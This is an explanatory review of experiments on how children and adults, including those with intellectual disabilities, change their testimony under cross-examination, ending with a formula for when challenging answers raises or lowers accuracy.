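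Another New Zealand experiment tested practice on children whose parents had coached them to lie about two activities in a session of computer games. The researchers kept the 79 children who told at least one of the lies in the first interview, and gave half the practice immediately before cross-examination. Practice again helped children keep their truthful answers, but it also appeared to help them maintain their lies. These children had just played the games and knew that the coached answers were false, so better memory probably doesn't explain why they kept lying. Practice seems to have helped them stick to what they had decided to say, whether or not it was true.

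## What happened when trainee barristers challenged children in London?

The New Zealand experiments focused on typically developing children, and researchers played the lawyer. Bettenay, Ridley and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-examination*, instead had nine trainee barristers play the lawyer and included children with intellectual disabilities. Barristers are lawyers who specialise in arguing cases in the English courts. An intellectual disability is markedly low intellectual ability, usually an IQ below 70, with difficulty in everyday functioning, beginning in childhood. Children with such disabilities face a higher risk of abuse than other children, and people tend to find them less credible as witnesses.

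The 90 children were aged 4 to 11 and went to mainstream or special schools in Greater London. Eighteen had a mild to moderate intellectual disability, with IQs between 47 and 67. Another 13 had IQs between 70 and 82, which psychologists call borderline, and 59 were developing typically. The typically developing group included some younger children so that its range of mental ages, as well as actual ages, was similar to that of the other two groups.

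### A magic show and a ten-month wait

The children watched a magician called Auntie Julie perform eight tricks in a 20-minute show at their school. She got them to call out and point. To keep the older ones interested, she told them she was testing a show for young children in hospital. Three to six days later, a researcher who had not been at the show interviewed each child, following the official guidelines for interviewing child witnesses in England and Wales.

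When prompted, the children with intellectual disabilities gave fewer correct details than the typically developing children, but the number of errors did not differ reliably between the groups. Errors therefore made up a somewhat larger share of what the children with disabilities said. In reply to specific questions, about 73% of their details were correct, compared with about 81% for the typically developing children.

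Ten months later, each child watched the recording of that interview with a trainee barrister, who then asked 23 questions over 20 to 25 minutes. Eleven repeated plain questions from the first interview, such as what the magician was called. The other 12 were challenges, and the barrister alternated between the two kinds. The researchers had written each challenge in advance as a series of up to four questions, adapted to the child's earlier answers. The table shows a challenge to a child who had said that Janet and John went up to help the magician.

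| Question | What the barrister does | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeats the child's answer and invites second thoughts | "is that still the case?" |
| 2 | Suggests a different answer | "Wasn't it Jack and Gill who went up to help?" |
| 3 | Claims to believe the different answer and blames the child's memory | "you've just forgotten isn't that right?" |
| 4 | Asks the child to accept the different answer as a possibility | "it could have been Jack and Gill" |

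In other challenges, the barristers disputed the child's whole account. One suggested that the child's friends had seen the magic show but the child had not, then asked whether the friends would be right to say so.

The barrister becomes more insistent over the first three questions, but in the fourth asks the child to concede only that something is possible. A child who has already refused three times can end the argument by agreeing, and even a confident adult might concede that much.

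### What counted as giving way

The barrister stopped as soon as the child gave way, either by withdrawing the earlier answer, agreeing with the barrister, or accepting another explanation as possible. For example, if the barrister asked whether friends who said there had been no tricks would be right, "They might be" counted as giving way. "I don't know" did not, and the barrister then moved on to the next topic. An independent coder listened to every interview and agreed with all the barristers' decisions, so the rules were applied consistently, but other rules could have produced quite different figures.

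Counting "They might be" raises the rate, as it could have for the last question in the New Zealand script, but there is a legal argument for counting it. *Intermediaries and cross examination resilience in children*, a 2021 paper by Henry, Crane and colleagues, points out that a defence lawyer could use even an admission that something was possible, because the prosecution has to prove its case to a high standard.

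By the same reasoning, "I don't know" should sometimes count as well. A child who named the helpers in the first interview and can no longer say who they were has also given the defence something to use. Leaving these replies out lowers the rate. So does moving on after one, because a child who said "I don't know" to the first question never heard the other three. But "I don't know" may be the most accurate reply a child can give after ten months. According to *Children's uncertain responses when testifying about alleged sexual abuse in Scottish courts* (2018), allowing children to express uncertainty makes the information they give more likely to be accurate. Counting every such reply as a failure would penalise children for being careful.

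The researchers also recorded how soon each child gave way. A child scored 4 points for giving way at the first question, 3 at the second, 2 at the third, 1 at the fourth and 0 for holding out. Across the whole sample, each instance of giving way scored about 2.5 points on average, between the scores for the second and third questions. The fourth question can therefore account for at most about half of the instances, even if all the others came at the first question. Without it, the children would still have given way to at least 3.4 of the 12 challenges on average. Some replies to the earlier questions may also have only admitted a possibility, so even this figure may be inflated.

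Giving way did not always make a child less accurate. The count covers every answer that a child changed or conceded, right or wrong, and four of the 12 challenges concerned things that had not happened at the show. A child who wrongly reported one of those things and then gave way would have corrected a mistake. Most of the details in the first interviews were correct, so most of the answers the children gave up were probably correct. But Bettenay and colleagues did not report right and wrong answers separately, so their figures cannot be used to calculate an abandonment rate or a correction rate.

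### How often the children gave way

All but two of the 90 children, or 97.8%, gave way at least once. Both exceptions were developing typically.

| Group | Children | Challenges at which they gave way (mean, out of 12) | Plain questions answered correctly (mean, out of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual disability | 18 | 7.11 | 5.50 |
| Borderline | 13 | 7.46 | 7.46 |
| Typically developing | 59 | 6.25 | 7.53 |

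The 97.8% figure is less informative than the means because it depends heavily on the number of challenges. If a child had an independent 25% chance of giving way to each challenge, 68% of children would give way at least once in four challenges and 97% at least once in 12. On average, children across all the groups gave way to about 55% of the challenges.

In London, 85% of the children changed at least one answer, compared with 70% in New Zealand. Bettenay and colleagues suggest that the use of trained lawyers in London may explain the difference. The London children were also challenged more times, which is at least as likely an explanation. The youngest New Zealand children typically changed three of their four answers, so the London children do not seem to have changed their answers more often per challenge. However, the London children were older on average and the scoring was different,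 so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of using lawyers.

The London experiment also had no group that answered the same questions again without being challenged. The unchallenged children in Fogliati and Bussey's experiment stayed accurate, but they had both interviews on the same day. Some of the London children would probably have changed a few answers after ten months anyway, even though they had just watched their own interviews.

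### What the small groups can and cannot rule out

The researchers used regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each factor is related to an outcome while holding the others constant. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave way, whether the researchers adjusted for age alone or for both age and the number of plain questions a child answered correctly.

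The study does not establish that the groups were equally resistant. On average, the children with intellectual disabilities gave way to 0.86 more challenges than the typically developing children. The published means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 fewer to 2.6 more, which is the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data. For the borderline group, the interval is about 0.9 fewer to 3.3 more. A very large disadvantage is therefore unlikely, such as children with disabilities giving way to nearly every challenge while other children gave way to half. But the study cannot rule out a disadvantage of two challenges in 12, which could matter a great deal in a trial.

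Allowing for memory also changes what the comparison measures. The children with intellectual disabilities correctly answered about two fewer of the plain questions, and the regression associated each fewer correct answer with giving way about one more time. They gave way less often than their recall would predict, so the adjusted estimate is that they gave way to about one fewer challenge than typically developing children of the same age with equally good recall. That comparison helps to show why children give way, but the unadjusted difference is closer to what a court would encounter, because a child's disability may also weaken their memory.

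The groups differed significantly overall in how soon children gave way, but neither disability group differed significantly from the typically developing group. A likely reason is that, in the adjusted estimates, the borderline group gave way sooner or more often than typically developing children, while the group with intellectual disabilities gave way later or less often. With only 13 and 18 children in the two disability groups, this pattern could easily be chance.

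The group of 18 also mixed children with mild and moderate disabilities, which may have different effects. Morrison, Forrester-Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Communication and cross-examination in court for children and adults with intellectual disabilities*, reviewed 24 studies and found only one that used a mock cross-examination, the London experiment. Several others measured whether people changed their answers after negative feedback from a questioner, which resembles a challenge. Children with moderate disabilities were generally more likely to do so than children without disabilities, whereas those with mild or borderline disabilities were not. One study found that 28 children with disabilities of mixed severity changed their answers more than either comparison group, but the children with moderate disabilities may have raised the average.

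A larger study of ordinary interviewing found a similar division. In *The influences of delay and severity of intellectual disability on event memory*, Brown, Lewis and colleagues compared how 46 children with mild or borderline disabilities, 35 with moderate ones and 125 typically developing children remembered a first-aid lesson. Morrison and colleagues report that children with moderate disabilities did worse in all areas and were more suggestible, while those with milder disabilities performed much like younger children of the same mental age. Child and Family Blog's *Child Witnesses with 'Mild' Intellectual Disabilities just as Capable* adds that this similarity extended to leading and misleading questions of the kind lawyers use in cross-examination. Nobody in that study challenged the children's answers as the barristers did, so it is only indirect evidence about whether children change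 their answers when challenged.

### Memory and anxiety

The strongest predictor of giving way in London was how many plain questions a child answered correctly. After the researchers allowed for age, this measure explained a further 25% of the variation in how often children gave way. Age no longer mattered once the measure was included. Bettenay and colleagues conclude that the best witnesses are not necessarily the oldest, and that investigators might predict resistance by checking how well a child remembers the event.

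This seems to conflict with Jack and Zajac's finding that the amount people first recalled had little to do with their accuracy under challenge. The timing of the memory tests may explain the difference. Jack and Zajac tested memory in an interview about eight months before the challenge, whereas the London children answered the plain questions during the cross-examination. Their answers therefore depended on what they still remembered, including anything they had picked up from the recording, and on their state that day, since a tired or frightened child could do badly on both the plain questions and the challenges. The result makes it hard to argue that memory plays no part in giving way, but, like the effects of delay, it does not show that the challenges altered anyone's memory.

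Bettenay, Ridley and colleagues (2015) examined the child's state more directly in *Changed responses under cross-examination*. They studied 83 children aged 4 to 11, who were first interviewed 3 to 6 days after a staged event and cross-examined ten months later. Cross-examination significantly raised the children's anxiety. Only anxiety and recall of unchallenged details significantly predicted how they performed; age, IQ and a separate measure of suggestibility did not. The ages and delays match those of the 2014 experiment, and the two samples may overlap, so the second paper should not count as independent confirmation of the result for memory.

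Anxiety may make children give way, but losing an argument with a barrister may also make a child anxious. Research on ordinary interviews offers some support for the first possibility. Almerigogna and colleagues (2007), in *A state of high anxiety*, found that children gave more wrong answers to misleading questions when the interviewer was unsupportive. Children whose anxiety rose more during the interview also tended to make more of these errors. But Ridley, Clifford and Keogh, in *The effects of state anxiety on the suggestibility and accuracy*, found no effect of anxiety on accuracy among 83 children aged 9 and 10 who answered questions about a video of a minor car accident. Answering questions about a video is very different, however, from having a lawyer dispute one's account.

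### Experienced barristers and a communication specialist

Henry and colleagues replaced the trainees with six barristers who had practised criminal law for 15 years on average, and let them choose their own words. About 11 months before the questioning, 176 typically developing children had seen two men give a talk about Victorian schools, during which one man pocketed the other's phone or keys. The barristers questioned the children, by then aged 7 to 12, over a video link on behalf of the supposed thief.

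The thief's statement contained seven false points. One was that a woman had set up the video camera, although no woman had taken part. The barristers had to put every false point to the child and could press each one up to four times. All but ten of the children (94.3%) agreed with at least one false point, and five agreed with all seven.

Every agreement in this study was an error, so the results are easier to interpret than those of 2014. But some agreements were not changed answers, because many children had said little or nothing about the disputed points in their first interviews. A child who had never mentioned the camera could accept the story about the woman without changing an answer. The 94.3% therefore combines giving way with ordinary suggestibility. "I'm not sure" again counted as resistance, because the children had been told they could say they did not know.

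The study's main purpose was to test intermediaries, communication specialists who assess a vulnerable witness and advise lawyers on how to word their questions. Thirty-three of the children had an intermediary beside them during both the first full interview and cross-examination. The intermediaries reviewed the barristers' questions beforehand and could interrupt to ask for simpler wording, but they did not interfere with the content.

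For each false point, a child scored 0 for agreeing at once, 1 for agreeing after further pressure and 2 for never agreeing. Children with an intermediary averaged 1.42. The other children had first been interviewed using one of three methods, and those groups averaged between 0.80 and 0.94. Children given the standard police-style interview averaged 0.85, so they must have agreed with at least 57% of the false points. The average for children with an intermediary implies that they agreed with between 29% and 58%.

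The children with intermediaries were older than some of the others, had lower average IQs and waited longer for the cross-examination. They had also recalled more in the first interview, probably because an intermediary had helped them then too. After adjusting for these differences, Henry and colleagues estimated the advantage over the standard interview at 0.63 points (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.88). The result applies to children who have an intermediary throughout an investigation, and may not hold for those who first meet one at trial.

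Much of the improvement may have come from changes in the barristers' questioning. With an intermediary present, 4% of their questions ended in a tag such as "didn't he?", compared with 19% to 28% in the other groups. They also made fewer false assertions. The children agreed with false statements in 5% of their replies, versus 13% to 15% in the other groups, but the share of replies that rejected a false statement hardly changed. The children may have faced less pressure rather than become better at resisting it, and the experiment could not separate these explanations.

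In this study, how much a child first recalled about the disputed points did not significantly predict resistance to the challenge once the analysis included the type of interview. This agrees with Jack and Zajac's result and again suggests that a child's earlier interview is a poor predictor of how the child will respond to a challenge months later.

Most children who had no intermediary accepted several things that had never happened, even though the conditions were gentle. The cross-examinations lasted less than nine minutes on average, the researchers chose barristers who were used to questioning children, and only 5% of the children rated their anxiety during the questioning at 8 or more out of 10.

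The wider project also recruited autistic children, but the team could not cross-examine enough of them for reliable results. Bettenay and colleagues had called for experiments with autistic children and with children who have Down syndrome or Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition. These groups differ in their memory strengths and weaknesses, so results from children with intellectual disabilities of mixed or unknown cause may not apply to them.

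## Do adults give way too, including adults with intellectual disabilities?

Some of the reasons that children give way apply less to adults. Adults can usually follow a complicated question, they understand that lawyers argue for one side, and they have less reason to assume that a barrister knows better. Yet the adults in Turtle and Wells's 1988 experiment also did worse on the cross-examination questions. Researchers have run far fewer such experiments with adults than with children, and the results conflict on how easily adults give way.

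### Twenty-two students and a trainee barrister

Valentine and Maras tested adults in conditions close to a real cross-examination in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (2011). Twenty-two students watched a video of a staged theft, recalled everything they could and answered specific questions. Half of them had first discussed the video with another student, not knowing that their partner had seen a slightly different version. These students picked up details from each other, and their accounts were less accurate than those of students who had watched alone.

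About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined each student, using the same techniques as in court. The barrister knew that an imaginary client would benefit if the student changed their evidence on four points. On these points, 73% of the students changed at least one answer, 14% changed three, and nobody changed all four. Accuracy fell by 26% overall.

In this small sample, 73% is 16 people and 14% is three. The 95% confidence interval for the 73% is about 50% to 89%. The other 13 students who gave way must have changed one or two answers each, so the students changed their answers on 22 to 35 of the 88 disputed points, or 25% to 40%. The London children gave way to about 55% of their challenges, and the youngest New Zealand children typically changed three answers out of four. The students were apparently less likely to give way to each challenge, although the events, delays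 and scoring rules all differed. This difference doesn't show in the share who changed at least one answer, which was almost the same for the students as for the 9- and 10-year-olds in New Zealand (70%).

After the cross-examination, the students who had discussed the video were no less accurate than those who had not. The misled and control groups of New Zealand children also ended up about equally accurate. But with only about 11 students in each group, Valentine and Maras could easily have missed a real difference. The students changed wrong answers as well as correct ones.

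The experiment had no group that answered the same questions again without a barrister, so some of the 26% may be due to ordinary forgetting over four weeks.

### Does giving way decline with age?

In *The effect of age and reminders on witnesses' responses to cross-examination-style questioning*, Jack and Zajac (2014) dealt with this problem by comparing each person's responses under two kinds of questioning. Their 128 participants, from 9-year-olds to adults, had seen a film eight months earlier. Jack and Zajac challenged each person's answers to some questions and only repeated the other questions. Eight months of forgetting should affect both sets of answers, so it cannot easily explain a difference between them.

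People of every age, including adults, were more likely to change an answer when challenged than when asked the same question again. The challenges also made them less accurate, but this effect shrank with age.

A challenge in the New Zealand style combines disbelief with confusing language, and confusing language alone can make witnesses much less accurate. In a 2010 experiment by Kebbell, Evans and Johnson, adults watched a video of an assault and then answered either simple questions or confusing ones such as "Is it not true that the woman did not go into the house?" Those who got the confusing questions were 41% less accurate. They had no earlier answers to defend and nobody had expressed disbelief, so the experiment measured the effect of the wording itself.

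### Leading questions that did no harm

Researchers at the University of Warwick tried to separate these factors in two online experiments, published in *Memory* in 2022. The participants, 181 in the first experiment and 352 in the second, watched a narrated slideshow about a woman stealing from a university department. They then answered 20 questions about it and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. Three to five days later, they answered 20 yes-no questions about the same details. The table compares four types of cross-examination question with simple ones.

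| Type of question | Example | Accuracy, first experiment | Accuracy, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | "Is it not right that the lockers … were blue?" | Lower | Lower |
| Double negative | "Is it not right that the lockers … were not blue?" | Lower | No reliable difference |
| Leading | A statement that the lockers were purple, ending in "isn't it?" | Similar | Higher |
| Leading, with feedback | "Most people said that the lockers … were purple. They're right about that, aren't they?" | Similar | Higher |

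The wording of the negative questions probably confused people. Someone who remembers blue lockers may answer "yes" to "Is it not right that the lockers were blue?", meaning that they were blue, but the researchers scored "no" as the correct answer. In the first experiment, people took about 8 seconds to answer a simple or leading question, 10 to answer a negative one and 14 to answer a double negative. Few participants used the option to add a comment to their yes or no, but those who commented on a negative or double negative question were more often right. Many of the errors were therefore probably not changes of mind, though a lawyer in court could still treat them as concessions.

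The result for leading questions is more surprising, because much research shows that they can distort what witnesses report. The last type in the table is also the only one that really challenges an answer, since participants saw the remark about most people only after answering "no" to a leading question. People who had rightly rejected a false suggestion gave way in about 11% of cases in the first experiment and in 13 of 255 cases (5%) in the second. Those who had wrongly rejected a true suggestion, which happened only in the first experiment, corrected themselves after the remark in 28% of cases.

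These rates are low, but the high accuracy for this type of question is partly due to the scoring. In the second experiment, the researchers left out another 66 people who accepted the false suggestion immediately and never saw the remark. Including them lowers accuracy from 95% to 75%. This does not affect the result for ordinary leading questions, which still produced more accurate answers than simple ones. But every leading question in the second experiment suggested something false, so anyone inclined to answer "no" to a leading question would have scored well without remembering the lockers.

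### Did the participants grow suspicious?

After the first experiment, the researchers suspected that the questions had made people wary. Sixteen of the 20 questions were negative, double negative or leading, and a person who could not remember a detail might have thought a leading question was a trick. The awkward questions may also have made people check their memories more carefully. People who received this mixture answered its few simple questions more accurately (73%) than a control group of 30 who received only simple questions (65%), although the two groups had done about equally well at first.

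The second experiment tested this idea by making only four of the 20 questions awkward. If a high proportion of awkward questions had caused the suspicion, leading questions should now have done more harm. They did not, and the researchers concluded that the results do not support the explanation. A single awkward question may still be enough to make an adult wary of that question.

The researchers also suggested that the first memory test had strengthened people's memories before anyone tried to mislead them, whereas in most such experiments participants receive the misleading information before their first test. But Valentine and Maras's students had also given a full account before meeting the barrister, and most still gave way on at least one point. An early test can't be the whole explanation unless its benefit wears off within four weeks.

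The form of the questioning is at least as likely to explain the difference. The Warwick participants sat alone at a computer with no time limit. Nobody watched them or waited for a reply, and the remark about most people appeared once, without follow-up. A barrister in the room can express disbelief, return to a point and try a new line of questioning when the first fails, and a student who keeps saying no has to say it to the barrister in person. If people give way mainly out of compliance, they should do so much less when nobody else is present.

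That interpretation is plausible, but the two studies don't test it, because the barrister's students also waited several times longer and saw a different event. Testing it would require an experiment that puts the same challenges to the same kind of people on a screen and in person.

Other experiments with adults suggest that the form of a leading question matters. Gous and Wheatcroft (2020) showed people a video of a hit-and-run, then cross-examined them with either directive leading questions, which pressed more strongly for a particular answer, or non-directive ones. The directive questions reduced accuracy the most. Neither a guidance booklet on cross-examination nor a rapport-building exercise beforehand improved accuracy. Preparation did help children in New Zealand, but they had practised answering such questions and received feedback, which a booklet cannot provide. Earlier comparisons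 of leading and simple questions had only about 10 to 20 people in each condition and gave conflicting results.

Adults can also lose accuracy without being challenged. In the first Warwick experiment, the control group's score fell from 73% to 65% in less than a week, though they only answered simple questions a second time. Some of the fall over four weeks in Valentine and Maras's experiment may be a similar loss.

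### Confidence as a predictor

In both Warwick experiments, people were more likely to change answers they had been less sure of. Each drop of 10 percentage points in confidence raised the odds of a change by 13% in the first experiment and 10% in the second. The odds of changing an answer were therefore about 1.8 times as high at 40% confidence as at 90% in the first experiment, and 1.6 times as high in the second. Wrong answers were also more likely to change than correct ones, even after the researchers allowed for confidence, but accuracy in the first experiment still fell overall.

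These figures don't separate giving way from guessing. In the second experiment, 16 of the 20 later questions were simple and put no pressure on anyone, and people who guess twice often give different answers. Low confidence may have predicted guessing as much as yielding to a suggestion.

Other research on adults links confidence more directly to outside influence. People with low self-esteem accept misinformation more readily (Thorley and Kumar, 2017), as do people who distrust their own memories (van Bergen and colleagues, 2010). In a 2017 experiment by Henkel, people who were told that they had done badly on a memory test became less confident and changed more of their answers than people who received neutral feedback. A challenge may therefore lower people's confidence and so make them more likely to change their answers. Henkel's result also makes compliance alone a less adequate explanation,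 because someone who has become less sure is no longer just humouring the questioner.

When challenged, people tend to change the answers they feel unsure about, so confidence helps a witness only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Witnesses who feel equally unsure about everything will change correct answers too. The Warwick results fit this account. Participants whose confidence had best separated their right answers from their wrong ones in the first test were more likely to become more accurate in the second. The effect was modest, since all the measures of confidence together explained only 8% to 10% of the differences between people in how much their accuracy changed.

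Lawyers who rehearse witnesses before trial often try to make them more confident, and going over an event repeatedly makes people surer of their memories of it. Rehearsal could therefore help honest witnesses keep their correct answers, but it could also make mistaken witnesses harder to correct, just as practice helped coached children in New Zealand maintain their lies. The Warwick researchers explicitly did not recommend boosting witnesses' confidence.

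### Adults with intellectual disabilities in court

Most of the adults in these experiments were students or paid volunteers. Adults with intellectual disabilities are more likely than others to be victims of crime, and people have often assumed that they make poor witnesses. Kebbell and Hatton (1999), in *People with mental retardation as witnesses in court*, a review with a now-dated term in its title, concluded that these adults can describe events accurately. Their accounts tend to be less complete than other people's and depend heavily on how they are questioned.

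Kebbell, Hatton and Johnson (2004), in *Witnesses With Intellectual Disabilities in Court*, examined what lawyers did in practice. They obtained transcripts of 16 trials in which the alleged victim had an intellectual disability and matched each, by type of crime, year and court, with a trial involving a witness from the general population. The 32 trials took place at eight English courts between 1994 and 1999, and 26 were for rape or sexual assault and six for assault.

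The lawyers asked both groups almost identical questions, so they apparently made little attempt to adapt to the witness. According to Morrison and colleagues, cross-examination contained more leading, negative, multiple and repeated questions than direct examination. The witnesses with intellectual disabilities gave shorter answers and were more likely to agree with a leading question.

Like the transcripts of child witnesses, these records don't show which answers were true. A witness who agreed with a leading question had not necessarily given way, because the lawyer may have suggested something the witness had never denied, or something that was correct. The study shows that adults with intellectual disabilities responded differently to nearly the same questioning, but it doesn't show that they abandoned more correct answers.

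Some of the adults with intellectual disabilities may not have understood what the lawyer was asking. In a Canadian study by Ericson and Perlman (2001), 40 adults with intellectual disabilities understood an average of 8 out of 34 legal terms, compared with 33 for adults without disabilities, even though 40% of those with disabilities had been involved in a criminal case, compared with 12.5% of those without.

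The transcripts also predate most of the English reforms. Morrison and colleagues point out, however, that the Court of Appeal developed its guidance on questioning vulnerable witnesses mainly in cases about children. They cite one exception, *R v Jones* (2018), in which the court quashed the conviction of an adult with significant intellectual difficulties, partly because he had been questioned unfairly.

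### What the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale measures

Most experimental evidence about vulnerable adults comes from a standard test, the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale. Psychologists use it to assess how a person might respond to questioning by the police or in court. *FASD and Intellectual Disability Equivalence* (Gilbert, Azumara and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The examiner reads out a short story and asks 20 questions about it, 15 of them leading. For example, one asks whether a woman's glasses broke in a struggle, though the story never mentioned glasses. The examiner then tells the person that they have made several errors, whatever their score, and asks all 20 questions again.

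The test produces two main scores, Yield and Shift. Yield is the number of leading questions a person goes along with. The examiner counts it before the criticism (Yield 1) and again afterwards (Yield 2). Shift is the number of answers the person changes after the criticism. The total suggestibility score is Yield 1 plus Shift.

The criticism is much like an empty challenge to the whole set of answers, because the examiner does not say which answers are wrong or offer a different version. Shift is therefore the test's closest measure of giving way. But it counts every change, including a change from a wrong answer to a right one, so it does not show how often people abandon correct answers or how often they correct wrong ones. Someone who first wrongly agrees that the glasses broke and then takes it back scores a point for Shift, just as they would for abandoning a correct answer.

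Gilbert and colleagues combined the results of 14 studies and found that people with intellectual disabilities were more suggestible than comparison groups. Their average scores were higher by 1.11 standard deviations on Yield 1, 0.91 on Yield 2 and 0.70 on Shift. A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary from person to person. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an intellectual disability is more suggestible than about 87% of the comparison group on Yield 1 and 76% on Shift.

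### Adults are not clearly more likely to change their answers

The combined figures mix adults with children, and this matters most for Shift. The largest difference in Shift, 1.72, came from a study of 11- and 12-year-olds. The smallest, 0.03, came from *Child and Adult Witnesses with Intellectual Disability* (Gudjonsson and Henry, 2003), which covered both age groups. Among its 221 adults, those with lower IQs remembered less of the story and went along with more leading questions, but IQ was unrelated to Shift.

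Morrison and colleagues cite four studies as finding that adults with intellectual disabilities were generally no more likely than others to change their answers after criticism. One, by Cardone and Dent, compared ways of presenting the story and asking the questions and had no group without disabilities, so it can't support that conclusion. The other three, including one by Gudjonsson and Henry, do support it. Another of the three, by Clare and Gudjonsson, had only 20 people in each group, so on its own it could have missed a fairly large difference.

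The third study, Milne, Clare and Bull's *Interrogative Suggestibility among Witnesses with Mild Intellectual Disabilities* (2002), made the test more realistic by replacing the spoken story with a filmed incident, which participants had watched 24 hours earlier. The 47 adults with mild intellectual disabilities were more suggestible than the 38 adults from the general population, but the difference came from the misleading questions, not the criticism. In both groups, those who remembered less of the film were more suggestible.

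For adults with mild intellectual disabilities, the better-documented risk is accepting what a question suggests. There is much weaker evidence that they abandon an answer more readily just because someone calls it wrong. The challenges in the New Zealand and London scripts contained both kinds of pressure. An adult with an intellectual disability might resist "Are you sure?" about as well as anyone else but be more likely to accept "It was really Jack, wasn't it?"

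Much less is known about adults with moderate disabilities. Gudjonsson and Henry's sample included 27 adults with IQs below 54, but most other adults in this research had mild disabilities. Among children, those with moderate disabilities tended to change their answers more, so findings about mildly disabled adults may not apply to adults with greater impairments.

The test may also exaggerate how suggestible people are about their own experiences. A short story read aloud is hard to remember, and people with poor verbal memory remember little that would contradict a leading question. White and Willner (2005) therefore wrote a version about a real event at a day centre for adults with intellectual disabilities. They tested people who had been there and people from another centre who had only heard the story. The witnesses were about a third less suggestible when the event had happened 18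 months before, and two thirds less when it had happened one month before. After one month, they were also significantly less likely to change their answers when criticised.

White and Willner tested only 20 people in each group, and not all of them completed both versions. The groups also came from different centres, which may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a high score on the standard test is a poor reason to dismiss an adult's memory of a recent event in their own life.

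The wording of a suggestion can matter too. In a study by Perlman and colleagues (1994), 30 adults with intellectual disabilities and 30 without watched a short film. Those with disabilities had the most trouble with false statements that invited a yes or no, such as a claim that a stranger knew where to find the key to an apartment. Cross-examiners often use such statements. Perlman and colleagues suggested that a statement of this kind sounds more certain than a question, and that a person may find it hard to contradict someone in authority.

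The adults in another study, by Bowles and Sharman (2014), were most easily misled by questions that assumed a false detail was true. They were also more confident in their answers to misleading questions than to control questions. If this is typical, a confident answer from such a witness may reflect the question more than the memory. But the study used only one question of each type, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

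Some people say yes to almost any question, whether or not it challenges them. Sigelman and colleagues (1981) asked children and adults with intellectual disabilities, whose average IQs were in the 40s or just below, pairs of opposite questions, such as whether they were usually happy and whether they were usually sad. Between 40% and 50% tended to say yes to both. Such a person would probably agree with a barrister's false version of events, but would also agree with the true one. Describing this as giving way under pressure would be misleading, and the remedy is different too. In a later study by the same group, multiple-choice questions with pictures produced more answers than open questions and did not encourage this habit.

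### The missing experiment

None of these studies cross-examined adults with intellectual disabilities about an event whose details the researchers knew. The studies that Morrison and colleagues reviewed included at least 652 adults with intellectual disabilities, but the only mock cross-examination in those studies was the London one, which questioned children. The review's search ended in early 2018, and no later experiment with such adults has been found, although one may exist.

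The available evidence does not fill this gap. The transcripts record real cross-examination, but they do not establish what actually happened, so readers cannot check the witnesses' answers. The suggestibility tests allow that check but do not involve a cross-examiner. White and Willner's study comes closest, because the participants had witnessed a real event and faced both leading questions and criticism of their answers. But the examiner followed a standard test and did not argue for a particular version of events.

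Adults might give way more or less often than the children in the London results. Adults with intellectual disabilities may be better than children at recognising that a lawyer is taking sides, but they may also have spent years depending on people who expect them to agree. *Narrative Practice in Investigative Interviews of Individuals With Intellectual Disability* cites research suggesting that they may feel compelled to give the answers that authority figures seem to expect. It is unknown how many correct answers they would abandon under a barrister's questioning, or whether they would return to them afterwards as the New Zealand children did.

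## Does challenge correct enough errors to make up for the right answers lost?

Challenging witnesses might be worthwhile, even if some right answers are lost, if it exposed enough mistakes and lies. John Henry Wigmore, an American legal scholar, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of the truth". Fogliati's thesis quotes this phrase as the usual reason for leaving cross-examination unreformed. Coburn also stresses that the defence needs some way to contest the evidence so that courts don't convict innocent people.

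Friendly questions seem to correct few lies. When Zajac, Irvine and colleagues used neutral questions, children who had lied tended to repeat their lies. A court that asked only such questions would keep nearly all of its witnesses' correct answers and nearly all of their errors.

### The break-even point

Whether a challenge raises or lowers accuracy depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct at first, *k* the abandonment rate and *c* the correction rate. If a questioner challenges every answer, a share *ak* of all the answers goes from right to wrong, and a share (1 − *a*)*c* goes from wrong to right. The net change in accuracy is

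(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

This is positive only when *a* is below the break-even point, *c*/(*c* + *k*). In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) states this rule for language models and uses it to explain why one model's estimated accuracy fell after a challenge while others' rose.

The rule applies equally well to people because it only involves counting answers, however a witness or model produces them. Each answer must be either right or wrong, both before and after the challenge, so if a witness retreats to "I don't know", someone must decide how to score that reply before applying the rule. If a witness swaps one wrong answer for another, accuracy stays the same and the rule still works.

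The accuracy at which challenge breaks even depends on the ratio of the correction rate to the abandonment rate. It is 50% if the rates are equal and 67% if the correction rate is twice the abandonment rate. For a witness who is right 90% of the time, challenge improves accuracy only if the correction rate is more than nine times the abandonment rate. Even if challenge corrected all of this witness's errors, it would lower accuracy overall if it also led the witness to abandon more than about 11% of their right answers.

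The 9- and 10-year-olds in New Zealand abandoned 43% of their correct answers. At that rate, any group that starts out more than 70% accurate will end up less accurate, even if the challenges correct every error.

### A worked example with adults

In the first online experiment at the University of Warwick, adults answered a mixture of simple, confusing and leading questions about a theft. About 76.6% of their first answers were correct. In the second test they changed 53.1% of their wrong answers and 31.9% of their correct ones, so the rule puts the break-even point at 0.531/(0.531 + 0.319), or about 62.5%.

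The participants had started well above that point, so their accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points. They changed 369 wrong answers to right ones and 724 right answers to wrong ones. A wrong answer was about 1.7 times as likely to change as a right one, but there were more than three times as many right answers as wrong ones to begin with.

The table applies the same two rates to groups with different initial accuracy. Only the 76.6% row describes the actual participants, and a group with much better or worse memory would probably have different rates.

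| Correct at first, per 100 answers | Right answers lost | Errors corrected | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12.8 | 31.9 | 59.1 |
| 50 | 16.0 | 26.6 | 60.6 |
| 62.5 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 62.5 |
| 76.6 | 24.4 | 12.4 | 64.6 |
| 90 | 28.7 | 5.3 | 66.6 |

The challenges probably caused only part of the 12-point fall, perhaps as little as 3 points, because a control group that only answered simple questions twice lost about 9. The formula counts every change between the two interviews, including changes due to guessing or forgetting.

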